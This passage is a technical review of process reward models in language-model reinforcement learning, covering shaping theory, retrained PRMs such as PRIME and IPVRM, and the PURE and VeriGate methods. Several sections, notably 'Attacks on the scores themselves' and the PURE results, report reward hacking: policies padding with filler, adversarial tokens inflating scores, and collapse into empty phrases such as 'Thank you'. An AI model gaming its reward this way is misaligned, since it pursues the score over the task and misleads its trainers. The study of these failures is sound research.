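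Even a uniform change can encourage padding. Suppose the policy has improved and retraining raises every score by 0.1. A filler step gets a weight of zero, because d is the same before and after it. Answering gets −0.1 on average, because the final potential stays at zero while the score it replaces has gone up. The update therefore favours filler until the critic adjusts to the new scores, and each further rise renews the effect. A higher λ weakens the effect, though less for long runs of filler, and the same is true of errors in a fixed PRM. Falling scores favour answering early.

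The trainer can correct the critic immediately by subtracting d(s) from its predictions. Alternatively, the critic can learn V from outcomes alone, and the trainer can subtract the current PRM score when it computes the weights. By the *PROMPTMINER* result, the PRM then doesn't affect the weights, so computing the shaping rewards is pointless.

Devlin and Kudenko found the same mismatch in learners that keep a table of Q-values, where a changing potential breaks Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and starting the table at Φ. In the earlier example, where the potential went from 0.5 to 0.8, both learners had an error of 0.3. If the second state's potential rises to 0.9 before the agent arrives, the shaped learner's error is 0.4, while the error of the learner that started at Φ is still 0.3. Only the action the agent just tried receives the extra 0.1, so the two learners may go on to choose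 different actions. The difference is temporary for a single agent that keeps learning under the usual conditions for convergence, but a language model's training run may end before such effects fade.

### Running normalisation

Many trainers divide rewards by a running estimate of their standard deviation, σ. If σ stays constant while the trainer processes a batch, exact shaping still cancels. If σ changes between the steps of a response, dividing by it has the same effect as changing the potential, and the remainder is

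Φ(s_1)(1/σ_1 − 1/σ_2) + Φ(s_2)(1/σ_2 − 1/σ_3) + …

For instance, if the score stays at 0.8 while σ rises from 1 to 1.25, the response gains 0.16, so a rising σ rewards the model for being in high-scoring prefixes during the change. Bahrpeyma also notes that normalising the combined reward can alter the balance between the task reward and the shaping, and suggests monitoring the two separately.

Normalisation matters more when each step is weighted by its own score difference. Suppose the typical difference shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05 as the model's steps become more uniform. If the trainer divides the differences by their running standard deviation, their effective weight rises fivefold without anyone changing a setting. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, the same fivefold increase, from α = 1 to α = 5, turned a small effect into a large loss of accuracy.

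### When the training target moves

The theorem's guarantee does not hold when each step is weighted only by its own score difference, because nothing cancels the step's new score. The update favours whichever step the current snapshot of the reward model scores highest, and retraining can change which step that is.

This makes retraining more useful than under exact summing, but also more dangerous. Because a fixed PRM becomes outdated, retraining it to track the current policy's chance of success brings the expected update closer to the correct one. But if a snapshot overrates some kind of filler, the policy learns to write it until a later snapshot corrects the error, and the theorem does not limit how far the policy drifts in the meantime.

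The total reward under Delta also changes with each PRM snapshot, because it includes the score of the first step: the total is αΦ_m(s_1) + R. In the earlier example, restating the question had a higher average total than a useful substitution, 1.48 to 1.35, because the PRM scored the restatement at 0.98. If retraining lowers that score to 0.70, the restatement's total falls to 1.20 and the substitution becomes the better first step. Retraining the PRM can therefore change the best policy under the training reward even when the task stays the same.

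Harutyunyan and colleagues made a similar mistake about what remains when they proposed dynamic potential-based advice in 2015. Their method turns advice into a potential for each action and learns that potential during training. They claimed that the best policies stay the same if the potential starts at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is false, because the agent's values are off by the current potential of each action, not by its initial value. In a grid of four squares, agents advised to move away from the goal never learned the shortest route. The paper's remedy leaves the reward unchanged, lets the advice influence the choice of action, and reduces that influence to zero during training.

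Lidayan and colleagues prove that a moving remainder becomes harmless if the potential has an upper limit and never falls during training. One such potential is the number of different actions an agent has ever tried. A potential between 0 and 1 can rise by 0.01 or more at most 100 times. After the last such rise, the potential left at the end of an episode can add less than 0.01 to any policy's return. The result does not cover PRM scores, because they fall as well as rise.

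### An unchanged optimum and stable learning

A model can still learn slowly or not at all when its training meets every condition of the theorem. A score that takes random values between 0 and 1, like the potentials in the maze, adds noise just as a poor fixed potential does. At a prefix with a 50% chance of success, it raises the mean squared weight from 0.25, the value with an accurate baseline, to 0.33.

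Behboudian and colleagues also repaired the flawed advice method by adding the current potential back when the agent chooses an action. This restored the best policies, but the agents learned more slowly than unshaped ones even when the advice was good. They learned slowly because their values came from earlier potentials while the correction used the latest one, a mismatch similar to the outdated critic's.

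Learning can fail to converge if the potential is built from the learner's own value estimates. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) set the potential to the current estimate times a number η. They prove that value estimates stored in a table converge if η is between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, and at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, the proof covers no positive η.

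A state one step away from a reward of 1 shows the danger. With a final potential of zero, the shaped value of that state is 1 − ηV, where V is the current estimate. If η = 2 and the learner replaces its estimate each time, the estimates run 0, 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and keep growing in magnitude. The potential at each stage leaves the best action unchanged, but the values never converge. If the learner instead moves a tenth of the way towards each new value, the estimates settle at 1/3. Such gradual updates may help explain why the team got its best overall results on 40 Atari games with η near 2, far outside the range that the proof covers.

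The estimates diverge because the learner builds its potential from returns that already contain that potential. A PRM avoids this loop if its training labels come from the outcomes of responses, because its own scores then never enter the labels.

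## Process reward models retrained alongside the policy

Reinforcement learning with an answer checker already grades every response, so retraining a PRM requires no extra outcome labeling. PRIME and IPVRM use these grades to update the PRM after each batch, and both did better with updates than with a frozen PRM. For IPVRM, updating helped only after the trainer corrected for unbalanced labels. Both methods always use differences between scores, so their experiments cannot separate the benefits of retraining and differencing.

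### Why a fixed PRM goes stale

A PRM's scores are least reliable on text unlike its training data, and a policy trained on those scores produces more of whatever the PRM overrates. If the scores estimate the policy's chance of success, the correct score for a prefix also changes as the policy learns. Suppose a policy initially succeeds 50% of the time after it tries small numbers and 30% of the time after it sets up an equation, and training raises these rates to 55% and 80%. A PRM fixed at the start still scores the small-number step 0.2 higher, so weighting each step by its own score difference favours the worse approach. Process advantage verifiers measure the prover's chance of success instead of the policy's, which may be why a fixed verifier kept helping after the policy outperformed its prover.

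*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) reports a clear failure with a fixed PRM. It used a method called AgentPRM to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the household tasks of ALFWorld. The PRM estimates an action's chance of success from the results of earlier attempts that took the same action in the same situation. The trainer samples two actions from one situation and makes the higher-scoring one more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the version whose attempts trained the PRM.

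With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the success rate reached 82%, then started to fall after 400 updates, dropping to 70% while the PRM's average score on validation data kept rising. To detect this problem, Choudhury also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose too.

AgentPRM uses the score itself, not the difference between successive scores. Using differences would not have prevented this failure, because both actions start from the same situation. Subtracting that situation's score would lower both by the same amount and leave their ranking unchanged.

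Choudhury lists two possible causes of the fall: a policy that drifts too far from the PRM's training data and a PRM trained on too few attempts. The experiment aimed to study the shortage of data while limiting drift, so it does not show that drift alone caused the fall. Retraining restored progress. Each time the success rate levelled off, Choudhury collected new attempts, trained a new PRM and continued. Success on 134 unfamiliar tasks rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and finally 88.1%, though the last gain was only three tasks. Each round also reset the penalty's reference point, which let the policy move further and may explain part of the improvement.

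A fixed potential from a policy with better value estimates also helped. One run with 10,000 attempts fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Adding the advantage under a reference policy to the PRM's training targets produced a steady rise to 82%. The value estimates for that policy came from 70,000 attempts, and Choudhury credits this larger sample with offsetting the noise.

The pattern is similar in math reasoning. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* trained Qwen2.5-7B on the scores of two fixed PRMs, and the policy eventually exploited both. Exploitation took substantially longer in the run that stayed closer to the starting policy, which is consistent with policy drift as a cause but does not establish it.

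### Token rewards from outcome labels

Retraining an ordinary PRM requires new step labels. Collecting them from sampled completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, takes 38.8 times as much computation as training a reward model on outcomes, according to Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*. Their alternative, the implicit PRM, needs only outcome labels. It compares two language models: π_φ, which learns from the labels, and π_ref, a reference. The score for a whole response y is

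r_φ(y) = β log [π_φ(y) / π_ref(y)],

where β sets the scale. Training raises this score for correct responses and lowers it for wrong ones.

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm turns the score into a sum. Here s_t means the prefix after t tokens. Token t, written y_t, contributes

r_t = β log [π_φ(y_t | s_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | s_{t−1})].

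If q_t is the running total of the token rewards up to token t, then r_t = q_t − q_{t−1}, so the token rewards are already differences in the potential q.

For example, if three tokens earn rewards of +0.4, −0.1 and +0.3, the running totals are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. The final total, 0.6, is the learned score r_φ(y). Exact shaping would subtract that 0.6 when the response ends, but the implicit PRM does not. Adding the token rewards to the outcome reward R gives R + r_φ(y), so a policy can earn more reward by raising the learned score without getting more answers right.

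Yuan and colleagues prove that the running total summarises the scores of possible continuations:

q_t = β log E[exp(r_φ(y)/β)],

where E averages over the ways π_ref might continue from s_t. Averaging π_φ/π_ref over these continuations adds up π_φ's probabilities for them, which sum to 1, and leaves only the ratio for the prefix. The result lies between the average score and the highest score, and a small β moves it towards the highest. With β = 0.05, if half the continuations score +0.1 and half score −0.1, q_t is 0.066 instead of 0.

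This identity holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. It guarantees that the running totals agree with the learned scores of complete responses, but not that those scores are accurate.

### How PRIME updates the two models

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, built PRIME around the implicit PRM. The policy and the PRM both start as copies of one fine-tuned model, which also serves as the reference, so every token reward is initially zero. Each round has five steps:

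1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 questions, and a checker grades them.
2. The trainer drops questions that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
3. The PRM scores every token of the remaining responses.
4. The trainer updates the PRM so that σ(r_φ(y)) better predicts each outcome, where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1.
5. The trainer combines the token scores from step 3 with the outcome rewards and updates the policy.

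PRIME scores each batch before training the PRM on it. In PRIME's experiments, rescoring the batch after the PRM's update raised the PRM's accuracy but left the policy's training rewards about the same.

To combine the rewards, PRIME computes b, the average token reward in the other responses to the same question, and subtracts it from each token reward. It adds up the results from the current token to the end. It then adds R − R̄, the outcome reward minus the average outcome of the other responses. Without discounting, the weight on token t in a response of T tokens is

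r_φ(y) − q_{t−1} − (T − t + 1)b + R − R̄.

The paper's main formula omits the division by length that makes b a per-token average, but its description and its GRPO version use averages.

The terms that depend only on the prefix act as a baseline, so the expected update is the same as for a single reward of R + r_φ(y) − bT on the whole response. PRIME gives every token a different weight, but its token rewards change the expected update only by adding a learned outcome score and by rewarding or penalising length. As in the process-reward version of GRPO, subtracting the average favours extra tokens when the average is negative and discourages them when it is positive.

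An experiment by Cui and colleagues supports this reading. They used the implicit PRM either as a baseline, with a weight of R − q_{t−1}, or as a reward, with a weight of R + r_φ(y) − q_{t−1}. The two weights differ only in r_φ(y), the learned score for the whole response. After 240 updates, the baseline version averaged 36.6% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, close to the 36.0% from training on outcomes alone. The reward version averaged 37.8% and matched or beat the baseline version on six of the seven. The benefit seems to come from the whole-response score, not from dividing credit among tokens.

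### PRIME with and without retraining

The main experiments started from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 28.8% on the seven benchmarks. The table gives averages after 240 updates with each of four training algorithms. RLOO, PRIME's default, uses the other responses to the same question as the baseline for each response.

| Algorithm | Outcome reward only | With PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 36.9 | 41.0 |
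| REINFORCE | 36.0 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 36.1 | 37.8 |
| PPO | 35.8 | 39.4 |

With RLOO, PRIME matched the outcome-only run's training reward with 40% as many updates, and its average rose to 43.9% after 592 updates. The gain appeared with all four algorithms, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

To test retraining, the team also prepared a PRM in advance using 500,000 additional responses. When frozen, this PRM was highly accurate at first at telling correct responses from wrong ones, but gradually became less accurate as the policy changed. PRMs that the team kept updating became more accurate, and the policy trained with the updated version of the prepared PRM did better than the one trained with the frozen version.

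The PRM that started as a copy of the fine-tuned model, without the additional data, produced the best policy. Cui and colleagues suggest that this PRM suited the policy better because it had learned only from the policy's own responses. If the trainer froze this copy at the start, it would score every token at zero, so training with it would be the same as outcome-only training. The scores of 41.0% and 36.9% under RLOO therefore also compare a retrained PRM with a frozen one, and the paper uses them this way. But the prepared PRM gives a more relevant comparison, because a frozen PRM that has learned nothing can't show what happens when a trained PRM becomes outdated as the policy changes.

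### Training a score for every prefix

Gao and colleagues (IPVRM) object that outcome labels constrain only an implicit PRM's total score for a response, not how that total is divided among the tokens. A wrong response with a total of −2 gives the same training loss whether its three steps score 0, −2 and 0 or +3, −1 and −4. The identity that Yuan and colleagues proved would determine the division if the PRM had the right total for every possible continuation. But most longer prefixes occur in only one training response, so the division depends on how the PRM generalises, and it may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany correct answers.

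IPVRM, short for implicit prefix-value reward model, keeps the log ratio but applies the outcome label to every prefix. Let V(s_t) be β times the sum of the log ratios up to token t. The prefix score is the average per token, v_t = V(s_t)/t, and the loss at each prefix is

- −log σ(v_t − m) if the response is correct,
- −log [1 − σ(v_t + m)] if it is wrong,

where m is a margin that pushes the two groups apart. The trainer averages this loss over all prefixes in a response.

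Each label records whether one continuation succeeded, not whether the step was correct. Labels from many similar prefixes together therefore reflect the chance of success. If m were 0 and the sample of responses were unfiltered, σ(v_t) would estimate that chance.

In practice, the scores are not probabilities. The initial training set pairs one correct and one wrong response to each question, which removes the difference in success rates between easy and hard questions. The margin of 5 also pushes scores towards the extremes. When the share of positive labels for a prefix rises from 50% to 60%, the v_t that minimizes the loss rises from 0 to 4.3, and σ(v_t) rises from 0.5 to 0.987. The margin still helped the model find errors, since removing it lowered the average ProcessBench F1 score from 39.1 to 37.0 for Qwen3-0.6B.

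### What IPVRM's difference measures

To train the policy, IPVRM uses the difference

V(s_t) − V(s_{t−1}) = β log [π_φ(y_t | s_{t−1}) / π_ref(y_t | s_{t−1})].

The paper numbers prefixes differently and writes this as V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t). The right-hand side has the same form as the implicit PRM's token reward and differs only in how π_φ is trained.

The loss trains the average v, but the reward is the difference between successive totals V. After 100 tokens with an average of 0.5, the total is 50. If the next token leaves the average unchanged, the total still rises to 50.5, so the token receives a reward of +0.5. Gao and colleagues state that this difference is neither a change in probability nor an unbiased estimate of the return. They use it as a local signal and keep the outcome reward to account for longer-term effects.

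They also tested how well the difference predicts success. At random points in Qwen3-0.6B's responses, they took the five most likely next tokens and completed the response once from each. Over 2,500 such branches, the correlation between the one-step difference and success was 0.023, about equal to its standard error. One token rarely decides the outcome, so even exact advantages might correlate only weakly with single outcomes. The prefix value predicted success better, with an AUC of 0.64, meaning that a randomly chosen success would rank above a randomly chosen failure 64% of the time.

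DistRL, the accompanying training method, updates alternative tokens only if their probability is at least 0.1. On average, 1.33 tokens per position meet this threshold, so many positions have no alternative to compare.

### Unbalanced labels in online updates

As the policy improves, most responses to easy questions become correct, and a PRM can lower its training loss by giving all of them high scores. In a run with Llama-3.2-1B, Gao and colleagues found that plain online updates quickly reduced the PRM's accuracy almost to chance, even though the trainer selected questions that had both correct and wrong responses. The resulting policy did worse than one trained with a frozen PRM.

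The team introduced two corrections based on μ, the fraction of correct responses to a question. One of them, dynamic loss weighting, multiplies the loss by 1 − μ for correct responses and by μ for wrong ones. If three of four responses are correct, each correct response has a weight of 0.25 and the wrong one 0.75, so the two groups have equal total weight.

The adaptive difficulty boundary adds log [μ/(1 − μ)] to the prefix score inside the loss. In the same example, it adds 1.1. The PRM's own score then needs to rise less for correct answers to this fairly easy question, and the wrong answer has a larger effect on training.

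Either correction alone prevented the collapse, but using both worked best. The corrections partly overlap. Once the weights balance the two groups, the added 1.1 lowers the best score for an uninformative prefix from 0 to −1.1. The trainer later removes this shift for the tokens the policy wrote by subtracting the average difference for the question.

On Qwen3-0.6B with DistRL, an implicit PRM updated online without the corrections gave an average accuracy of 14.7%. Replacing it with IPVRM raised the average to 15.4%, and adding the corrections raised it to 16.7%. In this comparison, balancing the labels improved accuracy more than changing the PRM's loss did.

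### Error detection and policy accuracy with IPVRM

IPVRM's largest improvement was in finding errors. On Qwen3-0.6B, its average F1 score on ProcessBench was 39.1, compared with 25.4 for the implicit PRM. On Qwen3-8B, the scores were 45.6 and 42.2. These tests scored each step by its own log ratio, which is the difference in V across the step. Using the running total over the whole prefix instead lowered the Qwen3-0.6B score to 32.1.

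IPVRM's advantage over the implicit PRM was smaller when the task was to choose the best of several complete responses. IPVRM averaged 28.1% and the implicit PRM 25.1% on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 46.8% and 46.7% on Qwen3-8B. The candidates came from the same policy as the PRM's training data, whereas ProcessBench uses a different format. This supports the objection that an implicit PRM can rank familiar responses well without learning which steps are wrong.

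The next table shows the policies' average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with eight sampled responses per question.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome-only GRPO | PRIME | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.3 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.7 | 33.5 | 34.4 | 36.3 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
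| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

DistRL with IPVRM had the highest average for every model. It beat PRIME by 3.3 points on Qwen3-8B, but it beat outcome-only training by only 0.5 or 0.6 points on the two Llama models. The paper does not report how much these results vary across repeated runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. PRIME did worse than outcome-only training on both Llama models.

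Using the current policy as the reference model π_ref, instead of the original fine-tuned model, raised DistRL's average from 15.2% to 16.7% on Qwen3-0.6B. Gao and colleagues attribute this to lower variance when the reference matches the policy that generated the responses. Cui and colleagues had found little difference between the two in PRIME.

### Joint training in other settings

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied joint training to agents that act over many turns. Its method, iStar, trains an implicit PRM on pairs of better and worse attempts, using the previous policy as the reference. It rewards each action with a log ratio, normalises these rewards across a group of attempts, and adds each to the outcome-based weight for its action. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, average success rates over three runs were 86.5%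 for iStar, 81.5% for PRIME and 77.4% for outcome-only RLOO.

A single-run comparison on the same task suggests that the way step rewards enter the update affects the success rate. Training on the outcome reward alone gave 76.6% success. Adding step rewards to the outcome reward before computing the weights gave 81.3%, and keeping a separate weight for each step gave 89.1%. Liu and colleagues did not include a frozen PRM in these tests, so it is unclear how much of the gain over outcome-only training came from retraining.

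Joint training can also be unstable when the reward model learns by distinguishing expert solutions from the policy's own. *rePIRL* (2026) reports this problem and reduces it by adding corrected versions of the policy's attempts to the expert data. Only failed attempts are still used as examples of the policy's behaviour, so the reward model no longer learns to give low scores to the policy's successes. Training takes about 1.4 times as long as with RLOO. For questions about long documents, *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) updates the reward model to keep it accurate as the policy learns to extract relevant evidence.

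### The missing comparison

A direct test would train four policies, using either scores or differences as rewards and either a frozen or a retrained PRM. No published study appears to have run all four combinations. PRIME and IPVRM each compare frozen with retrained PRMs, but use only differences. AgentPRM retrains its PRM, but it compares actions from the same situation, which makes scores and differences equivalent.

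*Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) tests differencing but not retraining. Its agents performed much worse when rewarded for the current progress score instead of the change in progress, because some failed attempts still collected high rewards. *AIRL-S* (2025) learns its PRM during reinforcement learning and reports better average results than PRIME and fixed PRMs, but the methods differ in more than whether the PRM stays fixed. A different method also called *AgentPRM* (2025) trains its PRM to capture progress between steps, and removing that part of the loss hurt performance. That comparison changes the PRM's training but does not test whether to reward the policy with scores or differences.

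The theory is also incomplete. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents whose shaping potential changes when a language model issues new weights. According to the paper, bounding the resulting bias when a learner reuses old rewards is an open problem.

An implicit PRM would make the four-way experiment fairly simple. The trainer would reward each token with r_t in the runs that use differences and with the running total q_t in the runs that use scores. All four runs would need the same outcome labels, the same rule for weighting tokens and the same treatment of the final score. Otherwise a gain could come from the learned score for the whole response, as it seems to in PRIME, rather than from retraining or differencing.

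## Exploits that differencing leaves open, and other remedies

Padding a response with correct filler exploits the way a trainer combines PRM scores, and differencing can remove that fault. But the PRM itself may give bad reasoning a high score, and differencing does not correct this. Clip, length penalties and normalisation don't correct it either, because they also rely on the PRM's scores. Other methods value a response by its worst step, restrict when the PRM is used, or train the PRM to link each step to the final answer.

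### Attacks on the scores themselves

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested two kinds of public PRM. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, estimates the chance of success, so the team scored a whole solution by its last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

The first test used edited solutions from ProcessBench. Rewording, reordering, lengthening or shortening the steps changed the average score by no more than 0.04. The table shows the average change after edits that should have lowered the score.

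| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserted an unsupported assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swapped in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Removed the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Skywork's scores hardly changed in response to the unsupported assumptions, though this is reasonable for a PRM that estimates success if the assumption does not affect the answer. The paper's text describes Skywork as the better of the two at detecting a swapped question, but the other PRM appears better on these averages.

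The second test was a search for tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A hundred tokens, optimised on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, raised the small Skywork model's average score on eight other solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The same attack raised the 7B Skywork model's score only from 0.32 to 0.38, and lowered the Qwen model's from 0.29 to 0.25. Most of this test's evidence for the paper's general claim that PRMs are exploitable comes from the smallest model.

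In the third test, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with GRPO, using only PRM scores as the reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every question with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The paper's headline result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, combines results from these two runs.

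Low accuracy alone is weak evidence of harm here, because the problems were far too hard for the policy. In *VeriGate*, versions of the same model trained on outcomes also solved only 0% to 3.3% of AIME problems. The rise in reward without a matching rise in accuracy is stronger evidence.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy had learned in the Skywork run by having another model reword its solutions to new problems. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain from training, a share the team attributes to style. The other 57% does not necessarily reflect better reasoning, since the policy may also have learned content that the PRM overrates.

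### Which exploits survive differencing

Neither of these runs rewarded extra steps, because each response received a single score, either its last or its lowest. In both runs, the model learned to exploit the PRM's scoring. Whether differencing would have prevented this depends on how the trainer uses the differences.

If the trainer sums the differences and sets the final potential to zero, both exploits disappear, along with everything else the PRM contributes. The differences for every response to a question would total −Φ(s_0), so the policy would learn nothing from them alone, and adding an outcome reward would make training match outcome-only training.

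If the final score is kept, the differences sum to Φ(s_K) − Φ(s_0). GRPO removes the constant Φ(s_0), so the Skywork run was already equivalent to training on these differences. The empty-sentence exploit would also still work, since a response that ends with a score of 1.0 gets the highest possible total.

One-step differences reward any step that the PRM overrates, so they directly reward the style exploit. If a confident phrase raises the score from 0.3 to 0.6, the step containing it gets +0.3. The optimised tokens would get about +0.6 if added as a single step.

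The policy could still exploit the empty sentence. Suppose the question scores 0.3, the final potential is zero and the trainer includes an outcome reward. A response that stops after the sentence gets −0.3, like any other wrong one-step answer. But if the model continues, the sentence gets 1.0 − 0.3 = +0.7, further empty sentences get zero, and an answer that is almost never right gets about −1. The policy would learn to open with the sentence and then put off answering. The outcome reward would barely counteract this on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

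The detours that Ai and colleagues suspected in MRT are a lesser concern, since one-step differences penalise the fall before they reward the recovery.

### Valuing a response by its worst step

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of scores with the minimum in a method called PURE. They noticed that people who use PRMs to choose among finished solutions often rank each solution by its lowest step score, whereas reinforcement learning adds the scores up. In PURE, the return for a step is

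- the lowest score from that step onwards, if the step is at or before the worst step,
- zero, if the step comes after the worst step.

When the value of a response is its lowest step score, padding cannot raise it, because adding steps never raises the minimum. A solution with step scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 has a value of 0.4, and still does after the model adds twenty filler steps scored at 0.9.

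To avoid rewriting the training code, the team approximates the minimum by changing each step's reward to

r_k × exp(−r_k/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

where r_k is the step's score and T = 0.1. Low scores receive most of the weight, and the sum of the new rewards is a weighted average close to the minimum. Padding can raise this average slightly. In the example, the twenty filler steps raise it from 0.41 to 0.47. The effect is smaller when the worst step scores much lower than the filler.

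The update also has a flaw like Delta's, because an earlier step's reward can depend on a later step. Suppose the first step scores 0.4 and the model then writes a final step. If the final step scores 0.9, the first step is the worst and the final step's return is zero. If the final step scores 0.3, it becomes the worst and its return is 0.3. The update therefore favours the final step that scores 0.3, although it lowers the value of the response from 0.4 to 0.3. The flaw does not arise if the new worst step has a negative score, as wrong steps did in Cheng and colleagues' example from their own PRM.

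The next table shows the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five mathematics benchmarks. The last column is for runs in which the trainer also checked answers for one tenth of the training problems.

| Starting model | Before training | Outcome reward only | PURE, PRM only | PURE, PRM and one tenth checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
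| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

PURE matched outcome-only training without checking any answers. Its runs with a PRM needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on 500 MATH problems. The best average across the five benchmarks, 53.3%, depends heavily on AMC 2023, which has only 40 problems. That model scored 82.5% on it, while the other two trained versions each scored 60.0%. On the other four benchmarks, the three versions averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%.

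All the PRM-only runs eventually ended in reward hacking, after about 270 updates in the run that the paper plots. The policies wrote irrelevant text such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. The PRM scores a response from left to right, so its score for a harmless first line can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to pad, but it also encourages policies to leave out the work, because each further step can only lower the value of the response. The Qwen run by Tiwari and colleagues also used the lowest score and collapsed into a single empty sentence.

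Two other failures came from different parts of the training setup. When the team subtracted the average process reward from every step, the model learned to write its whole solution as one very long step, because the subtraction penalised each additional step, as it can in GRPO with process rewards. In another run, which doubled the process rewards and also checked answers, accuracy collapsed after 365 updates. The collapse came within five updates of the model's first long, repetitive response that the answer checker marked correct. Giving such responses zero reward did not help much, because the model found kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

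### A second test of PURE

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used PURE's code with two PRMs, both built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained on solutions from PRM800K. One learned from the human labels, while the other learned without labels, from the probabilities that the same language model assigned to marking each step right or wrong.

With the supervised PRM, training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 updates, compared with about 270 in the original work by Cheng and colleagues. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lasted several hundred updates. Checking answers for a tenth of the problems did not prevent Qwen2.5-Math-7B from collapsing, and one of three such runs on Qwen2.5-7B failed before the trainer saved its first checkpoint. The PRM-only runs used twice the original learning rate, which may have hastened their collapse. The runs with some checked answers used the original rate, so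 a higher learning rate cannot explain their failures.

The unsupervised PRM resisted hacking for longer. Both mathematics models completed training on its scores alone without signs of hacking, and the 1.5B one averaged 47.3% on three benchmarks, compared with 43.2% for outcome-only training. The general 7B model did exploit it, after about 100 updates instead of 30, by stopping after one sensible step. The authors do not fully understand why this PRM was more robust. It was worse at finding errors, with an average F1 score of about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the PRM in the original PURE work. Error-detection benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to how long a model can train on a PRM's scores before exploiting them.

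### Limits set by the answer check

When some attempts in a group pass the answer check and others fail, *VeriGate* uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. When all of them fail, it uses the PRM. The PRM can therefore never make a wrong answer earn a higher reward than a correct one in the same group.

But when every attempt in a group fails, the method adds up future step scores, which brings back the incentive to pad. Suppose one failed attempt has five steps and another has ten, all scored at 0.9. The sums at their first steps are 4.5 and 9.0. The trainer subtracts the average over all fifteen steps, 4.2, which leaves +0.3 for the short attempt and +4.8 for the long one. It then divides both by the same standard deviation. The paper proves that the weights stay the same if the policy finds a trick that adds a constant to every sum. The proof does not cover a trick that adds a constant to every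 step's score, because longer responses then gain more.

The PRM is also used on many questions. Before training, the 1.5B policy got every attempt wrong on 46% of MATH questions and on 83% of questions in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. Once the policy starts to solve a question, the reward comes from the answer check instead.

The table gives the 1.5B model's average accuracy over six benchmarks after different kinds of training. The "whole-response" versions multiply the step scores together to make one reward.

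| Training | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| PRM, one whole-response score | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| PRM, future step scores added up | 21.7 | 27.8 |
| PRM, each step's own score | | 25.3 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 24.8 | |

The gate made the largest difference, and it improved both versions that were tested without it. Adding up future scores worked better than using each step's own score, so the incentive to pad did not outweigh the benefits of adding them up in this experiment. *VeriGate* reports an improvement of about 20% over GRPO, but this is an average of relative gains. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points, and about two thirds of that came from one test. For the 7B model, the gain was 1.6 points.

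Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, apply the PRM in every group but remove its average bonus for wrong answers. Each response receives its usual outcome weight plus a multiple of its process score, which is an average of step scores with a penalty for sudden fluctuations. For wrong responses, the method first subtracts the average process score of the group's wrong responses. One solution in the paper wrongly assumed that four variables were equal but still scored 0.736. Subtracting its group's wrong-response average of 0.643 reduced its score to 0.093.

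The paper argues that this centring reduces noise without changing the expected update, because ∇ log π averages to zero. That average is zero over all responses, but not over the wrong ones alone. Making every wrong response less likely makes correct ones more likely, so subtracting about 0.56, the average process score of wrong responses, from each wrong response's score is roughly equivalent to adding 0.56 to the process score of every correct response. The method therefore works partly by strengthening the outcome reward.

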